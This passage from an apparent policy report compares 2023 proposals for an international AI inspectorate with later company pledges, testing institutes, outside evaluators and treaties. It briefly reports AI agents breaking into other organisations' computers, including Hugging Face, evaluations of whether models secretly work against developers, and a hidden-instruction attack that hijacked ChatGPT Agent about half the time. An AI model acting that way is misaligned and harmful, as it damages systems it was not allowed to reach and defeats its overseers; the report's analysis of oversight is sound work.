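| Verdict | Replaced by a substitute | Unadopted | |

Under the rule about function, a strict total of 4 again does not count as partial adoption. The state laws match another part of the July 2023 paper much better, because Anderljung and colleagues also called for registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Their paper came before the laws, so it may have influenced them.

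Nobody founded the agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed, and no government has certified another's AI regulation. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on chip exports came closest to certification.

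## Company pledges and national testing institutes in place of an inspectorate

Companies and governments took on parts of the job that OpenAI's founders had wanted an international inspectorate to do, under arrangements that depend on the companies' consent. Companies promised to assess their own models and, from 2026, to give outside evaluators access. Governments set up institutes that tested some models before release.

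### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, two months after OpenAI's post, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Before releasing a model, they would have people attack it to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

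The July promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. OpenAI's proposed agency would also have excluded the products of the time. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a way to monitor the promises.

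On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies had signed by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This was the closest companies came to accepting a limit on training after 2023. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides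 whether a model has crossed them.

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the whole system. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signers did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed pledges in 2023, were not among the six.

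| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main promises | Test models, protect them and report on them | Publish a safety framework; stop if the risks stay too high | Internal controls, an outside evaluator and board oversight |
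| Who checks | Nobody | Each company reports on itself | An evaluator that the company chooses |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None; Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" |

### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

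The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80 and Google 77. Apple scored 13, but had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those with no sound or image models passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, and only the lower figure fits their scores for individual companies. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could share non-public information with the government through agreements with the American testing institute.

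A company may have scored low because it kept its work secret, not because it neglected its promises. Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and detailed descriptions of security can help thieves. A high score does not show that the promises changed what a company did. The companies that signed in July averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were already closer to the promises.

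The Seoul commitments are easier to check, since a company has either published a framework or not. Twelve of the 20 signers have published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six because it leaves out IBM and Samsung.

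Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies handle risk, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. But the criteria are SaferAI's own and much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company broke most of its promises.

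None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven gave internal auditors no role. Many described their most important decisions with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes a breach hard to prove. xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

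The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, ranked Anthropic first overall and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Seoul pledges. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it is not neutral, but its ranking of Anthropic is consistent with the other two studies, which placed the company first or second.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

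Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

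Anthropic now publishes roadmaps with safety goals and regular reports on risk. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February the company set a goal that by January 2027 it would be able to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. It declared the goal met in October 2026. A dated goal is easier to check than a phrase like "as appropriate", but Anthropic both sets the goals and decides when it has met them.

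The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, though he credits it with announcing the change openly. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic did so and faced no penalty other than criticism.

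Kaplan's reason is also an argument for an inspectorate, because a careful company would not fall behind by meeting a standard that every leading company had to meet. Anthropic later showed that it could still hold back alone. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause applied to releases, not training, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

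### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access". These arrangements would have been the closest yet to resident inspectors.

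The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed over who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

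Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The companies' fear of exposing confidential information is reasonable, and states have the same fear about the IAEA. But the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

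A report from the summer gives some idea of how this works in practice. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure and tone after the company commented. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

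OpenAI's own staff may also hesitate to talk. In October the company dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was their contact with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table draws on the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

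| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal models |
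| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

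None of the evaluators can read the staff's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that this was a glaring omission. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It says the assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That seems right, because the Accord requires only some independent evaluation, though Altman's September promise was much broader.

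Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, doubts that the assessments are independent at all. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is a more important criticism for a comparison with an inspectorate.

### The national institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in the days around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce, and the American one became part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency. The two agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. In November 2024 an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. The network tested Llama 3.1 in its first joint exercise. Anyone can download this Meta model, so no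 company had to disclose confidential information.

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In late 2025 the network adopted a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. All three dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the institutes continued to test models.

Testing before release usually goes as follows.

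1. **Agreement.** The company signs a voluntary agreement with the institute. In August 2024 OpenAI offered the American institute early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.
2. **Access.** The company supplies unfinished versions of the model and sometimes the final candidate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside testers both for its o3 model.
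3. **Tests.** The institute measures whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to get round its safeguards.
4. **Results.** The institute tells the company what it found. The company decides what to fix and when to release the model, and may publish some of the results.

The tests can find serious faults. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent through hidden instructions. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and pose as the user on other websites.

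The institutes cannot delay a release, though, and they have nothing like the IAEA's "significant quantity" to measure against. Anka Reuel, who had joined Marcus in calling for an international agency in 2023, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. An international inspectorate would have had the same scientific problem, but it would have had the advantage of a right to see the models.

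### The American block on British testing

Britain's institute can easily lose access to new models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

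Later that month the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico's sources, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

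Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute could again test models before release. It was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan said he was confident about the new arrangement, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

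The American government had a plausible security reason to examine the models first, since they could help attackers. But Britain's testing institute, the best-funded in the world, could only ask for access, so it had depended on the goodwill of two companies and a foreign government. IAEA inspectors also depend on cooperation, as events in Iran showed, but a country that shuts them out breaks a treaty, and the Board can report it.

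### Did the pledges replace binding rules?

Critics say that pledges let politicians treat the problem as solved, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of action. Events in autumn 2026 give the critics some support. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, and CNBC quoted Trump commending the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

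But the timing weakens this argument. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order 20 months before the Accord, so his administration already opposed such rules. The July 2023 pledges did not prevent regulation either, since Biden's order made some reporting compulsory three months later.

Others think pledges build habits and expertise that lawmakers can use. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time of the Seoul summit that the commitments would help lay the foundation for national regulation. Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Some regulation has followed. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a safety framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation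 is still unclear. Even thezvi, a critic of Anthropic's reversal, accepts that the company's 2023 policy helped bring about the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that lawmakers in California and New York then wrote the idea into law.

A law of this kind also has the weaknesses of the pledge it copies. A company that can be fined for breaking its own commitments has a reason to keep them vague. California's law also did not prevent Anthropic from removing its promise to pause less than two months after the law came into force.

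Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two views.

| Where to look | If pledges displaced law | If pledges prepared the way for law |
|---|---|---|
| Debates on bills | Legislators cite the pledges when they vote against a bill | Drafters take ideas or wording from company frameworks |
| Lobbying | Signers oppose laws that require what they already promised | Signers support such laws |
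| Content of laws | Laws require no more than companies already do | Laws add duties that companies had refused |
| Testing | Ministers call voluntary testing sufficient | Testers gain a legal right of access |

In the EU and a few American states, the record so far fits the second view better. Drafters took the idea of frameworks from companies, and Illinois will add yearly audits, which most companies had not promised. Amodei's essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines proposals for legislation with a list of steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. But neither Britain nor the United States has given its institute a legal right to see models.

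The Accord's signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The pledges will have prepared the way for law if Congress gives outside evaluators a right of access and publication, but the critics will have been right if members cite the Accord as a reason to drop such a bill.

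This evidence has little bearing on an international agency, because no government had a plan for one that the pledges could have led it to abandon.

### The score

The table compares the pledges and the institutes with the agency that OpenAI's founders described. The strict rater counts only the Accord, the closest pledge because it includes outside evaluation, and Britain's institute, the closest of the institutes. The lenient rater counts all the pledges and the whole network of institutes together.

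| Feature | Accord, strict | British institute, strict | Both, lenient | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 | 1 | 1 | The institute tests some models, which is part of an inspector's job. Outside evaluation under the Accord had barely begun. |
| Powers | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nobody can demand access or stop a release. A lenient rater credits the institutes' agreements with companies. |
| Membership | 1 | 0 | 1 | Six leading American companies signed the Accord. The institute belongs to one country, and China is not in the network. |
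| Legal form | 1 | 1 | 1 | Companies have signed documents, but no treaty binds them. |
| Resources | 0 | 1 | 1 | The institute has its own staff and budget, far smaller than the IAEA's. |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 | |

The verdict is again "replaced by a substitute". The institute's strict score is one point short of "adopted in part", which it would reach if a rater gave it a point for powers. That point seems undeserved because another government could interrupt the institute's access with a request to two companies.

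OpenAI's proposal was at most a possible influence on the White House pledges and Britain's taskforce. OpenAI signed the pledges, but there is no evidence that its founders wrote them. Britain was already planning its taskforce when OpenAI published its post.

Belfield expected the agency he proposed to grow out of the institutes in small steps. By the end of 2024 governments had completed the first two, testing models and linking the institutes in a network. Two years later, the institutes still had no agreed standard for monitoring companies, and Britain had just spent several weeks trying to regain its place in testing models.

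## Existing international bodies that took up AI

While national institutes tested models, existing international organisations took on much of the other work proposed for new bodies. They wrote standards, collected companies' reports, finished a treaty and gave governments a place to meet. Each did the work that suited its powers, so the results cover many subjects but require very little of companies.

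| Arrangement | Main dates | Legal force | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 process began in May 2023, code in October 2023, OECD reporting from February 2025 | Voluntary | G7 countries and the EU wrote it; companies choose whether to report |
| Global Partnership on AI | Founded in 2020, merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 | None | 44 countries |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Preparatory work from 2019, open for signature since September 2024 | Binding on those that ratify it, but not yet in force | 20 countries and the EU have signed |
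| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Agreed in September 2024, first session in July 2026, next in May 2027 | None | All 193 UN member states |

### The G7 code and the OECD

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they published principles and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. In the code's eleven points, they ask companies to look for dangerous abilities before and after release, publish their models' limits, share information about incidents, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. Companies had already promised the White House much of this in July.

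The G7 finished the code in five months because only seven countries and the EU had to agree on it, and a voluntary text needs no ratification. But the G7 has no permanent staff and a different member hosts it each year, so it could not easily follow up on the code. The OECD could, because it has a secretariat in Paris and had adopted its own AI principles in 2019. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other countries and the EU now support those principles.

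Since February 2025 the OECD has asked developers to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and it publishes the answers. The OECD works this way in many fields, gathering comparable information and letting readers draw conclusions. It has no inspectors to check the answers against what companies do, and a company can decline to answer without penalty.

In July 2024 the OECD also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which had grown out of a 2018 Franco-Canadian plan for an intergovernmental panel. The partnership began in 2020 as a way for governments to sponsor experts' projects. The merger gave countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, a place in the OECD's AI work, but China is not a member of the partnership.

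The G7's own interest in the code has been less steady. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the reporting scheme was updated in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, and that the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process. At their summit in Évian, France, the leaders had lunch with AI executives and adopted a declaration on children's safety online. The code continues mainly because the OECD's staff still run the questionnaire.

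### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe has 46 members and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its ministers made AI a priority in July 2019 and soon set up a committee, which recommended a binding treaty in December 2020. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, the ministers told a new committee to negotiate one. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, found that the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it had its own negotiating instructions that November, because the EU had not finished its AI Act. Serious bargaining therefore began only in spring 2023. The ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September.

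The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. It requires governments to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights, and let people challenge decisions that rely heavily on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). Each country must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the members. The conference can interpret the treaty and make recommendations, but it cannot impose fines.

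Article 3 contains four large exemptions:

- **Companies.** The treaty applies automatically only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures".
- **National security.** Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their security, though these must still respect international law.
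- **Defence.** Military matters are outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research.** Systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The United States insisted on the exemption for companies, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the Biden administration had little authority to promise to regulate companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted out.

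On national security, the American and EU positions were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits. But EU countries had just exempted national security from the AI Act, and the Commission had no authority to negotiate about it. The United States and the EU, the two most powerful negotiators, therefore each got the exemption that matched their domestic position.

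Signatories have already chosen different obligations for companies under the treaty. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, and Norway will also apply the principles to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption is the most important one for frontier AI. The treaty usually does not cover an unreleased model in a company's laboratory, and many of the 2023 proposals would have required inspections or a licence at that stage.

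### Did treaties stall?

The convention is the best test of the claim that AI treaties stalled after 2023. Negotiators finished the text in about two years, but governments have been slow to ratify it.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet lists every G7 member as a signatory, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

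The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including three members. No EU country has signed in its own name, so those three will probably have to come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. The treaty would take effect three to four months after these ratifications.

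Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. In his account, a government that signs can already claim to support human rights in AI, so it gains less from ratifying, which is harder and may require a vote in parliament and new laws. Ratification would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually turn vague principles into specific expectations. Signing still has some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

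Jimoh's explanation is plausible, but ordinary delay could also explain the missing ratifications. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which many countries outside Europe have since joined, took about 31 months from signature to entry into force. To match that, the AI convention would need its four missing ratifications by the end of 2026. Hoxtell expects the AI convention to get enough ratifications eventually, but thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

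Governments never began negotiating the compute cap or the treaty for an inspectorate. The one treaty they did negotiate was already under way, dealt with familiar rights and left out the activities that the largest powers most wanted to protect. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, an essay on the political science blog The Loop, argues that these exemptions are a bad sign for any binding UN treaty. It compares such a treaty with the ban on nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear states it is aimed at has joined.

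### The UN's Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring every government into one discussion. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 in the same resolution as the scientific panel, and the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first AI forum where all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and campaigners.

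The United Nations (2026) lists four themes for the session: opportunities and implications of AI, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The Dialogue has no organisation of its own. Its joint secretariat consists of the Secretary-General's office, the UN's digital office, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU coordinated the preparations.

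Those preparations lasted six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Because governments decide what the UN does, this difference helps explain why UN members have been more willing to build training networks than an inspection body.

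Some speakers in Geneva connected the two priorities. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, said that one of the least-discussed divides was the lack of capacity for oversight (ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*). A country that cannot evaluate AI systems cannot enforce standards for them. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected that too many discussions take place in Geneva.

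The Dialogue can compare national approaches and publicise problems, but it cannot make rules. Its mandate includes only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting where some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others thought the discussion too abstract.

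### How existing bodies made new ones look unnecessary

An organisation with a mandate can begin work without waiting for governments to found it. The G7 benefited most from this, and the UN and the Council of Europe benefited less. The UN took 22 months to hold the Dialogue after agreeing to it, and the Council of Europe took more than four years to get from its first committee to a finished text. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization went from proposal to signed agreement in just under a year. Speed seems to depend at least as much on how many governments must agree, and how much they have to promise, as on whether a body already exists.

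Existing bodies also reshape a task to fit what they already do. The OECD compares information, so its oversight of companies took the form of a questionnaire. The Council of Europe protects people from abuses by the state, so its treaty is strongest on government use of AI and weakest on private laboratories. The ITU, which works on telecommunications, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and the chiefs of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, and it made its priority the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a serious problem, but solving it would not help control a dangerous model.

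Once several bodies are active, a government can point to them when asked for a new one. The governments at Bletchley had already declared that they would cooperate through existing international forums. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after it began.

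The evidence for this last step is the weakest. No government seems to have said publicly that it rejected an inspectorate because the OECD collects reports or the UN holds a dialogue. The United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel, so it probably would not have accepted inspectors even if the other bodies had stayed out of AI. The existing organisations probably made it easier for already reluctant governments to refuse.

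### The United States and China at the 2026 summits

The American government took part in the Global Dialogue only at the working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

The United States put more effort into Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. A summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June produced a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release and rules out compulsory licensing. At the summits, his administration offered other countries trade and technology,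 but no common rules for developers.

At an event in Shanghai in July, China presented itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. Its main offer was the World AI Cooperation Organization. The government also released an action plan there for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open technology and security.

Participants at the July meeting, which American and European think tanks organised, doubted what both Pax Silica and the new Chinese organisation offered. Several asked what Pax Silica would give its members without a public plan, and said that many signatories mainly wanted reassurance about access to American models. Speakers described the Chinese organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries more through freely available models than through diplomacy.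 The remarks are anonymous and mostly reflect a Western view.

According to Tanner and colleagues, neither government's position included international inspection or a limit on training. Participants also feared that the two initiatives together would push other countries to choose a side.

### Do many overlapping bodies suit AI?

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, funds, scientific bodies and coalitions of cities. The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons why it suits AI:

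- The tasks differ so much that a division of labour makes sense.
- Each body can choose its members, so a small group can act where the whole UN would be stuck.
- Cooperation can begin with voluntary agreements, because treaties take too long.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue that centralising AI governance would be premature. They compare the present arrangement with the internet, which has no central authority and sends data around broken links. Similarly, they write, several bodies working on the same problem can keep going if one of them fails. They add that this duplication allows experiments, since some efforts will work better than others.

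They describe the network a little too optimistically. They wrote that the Council of Europe's 46 members and 36 other states had signed the convention, but even in late 2026 it had only about a quarter that many signatories. The comparison with the internet is also limited, because a machine that ignores common protocols cannot communicate, while a company that ignores a safety rule may gain time on its rivals. Experiments are useful only if someone measures the results, and the UN's scientific panel found that governance instruments rarely include such measurement.

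The argument for using existing bodies instead of a new agency is stronger where countries want different things or know too little to write good rules. An agency founded in 2023 might well have locked in the wrong threshold. The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire are easy to change, and officials changed the questionnaire in 2026.

Inga Ulnicane, who studies technology policy, accepts that AI governance has many centres but asks who controls them. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines the Hiroshima process, the OECD's reports and the Bletchley summit, and finds that a few developed countries dominate. Ulnicane also argues that these efforts treat AI mostly as a risk for experts to manage and give the public little say over what the technology is for, a narrow approach she calls a "governance fix".

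The Global Dialogue answers part of Ulnicane's criticism because every country can attend, but it cannot make rules and has only one more session. The convention has more legal force, but a much narrower group wrote it. China, India and Russia were absent from the talks, and few poorer countries took part. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society and industry observed the negotiations, but Hoxtell notes that governments kept them out of the drafting group. Ulnicane's point about power therefore still holds, even though more countries can now take part in at least one of these bodies.

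Some duties also belong to no international body. The Carnegie Endowment itself warns that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, repeat one another's work and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. Military AI is one gap, because the convention leaves out defence and the UN resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military AI. Another is checking safety tests. The Hiroshima code asks companies to test frontier models before release, but no international body has to check that they did. One participant in July suggested that the UN could coordinate the existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra. That would address the lack of coordination, but the UN could not make those bodies take on duties that none of them has accepted.

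Ho and colleagues wanted one body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, to do much of this work. The strict rater compares that body with the Hiroshima code and the OECD's reporting, and the lenient rater also compares it with the convention and the Dialogue.

| Feature | Strict | Lenient | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | 1 | The code sets broad standards, but no body checks whether developers meet them. |
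| Powers | 0 | 1 | Reporting is voluntary. A lenient rater credits the reviews planned under the convention. |
| Membership | 1 | 2 | The G7 includes the United States but not China. The Dialogue includes both. |
| Legal form | 0 | 2 | The G7 leaders issued a statement. The convention is a treaty, though not yet in force. |
| Resources | 1 | 1 | The OECD has staff for this work, but far fewer than a new agency would need. |
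| Total | 3 | 7 | |

"Replaced by a substitute" is a fairer verdict than "adopted in part". The second verdict depends on combining the Dialogue's membership with the convention's legal force, as the network argument would suggest. But China takes part only in the Dialogue, which imposes no duties, and the United States will probably not ratify the convention.

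## Why scientific assessment moved faster than agencies and treaties

The scientific panel is the only proposal from 2023 that governments adopted outright. The table lists all twelve scored proposals by strict score. The last column gives the first step towards the closest outcome, even if governments took it before 2023.

| Proposal | Strict | Lenient | Verdict | First concrete step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
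| IPCC-style panel | 8 | 9 | Adopted | November 2023, Safety Report agreed at Bletchley |
| Shared computers for academics | 6 | 8 | Adopted in part | 2018, EuroHPC |
| European AI laboratory | 4 | 6 | Replaced by a substitute | November 2025, RAISE |
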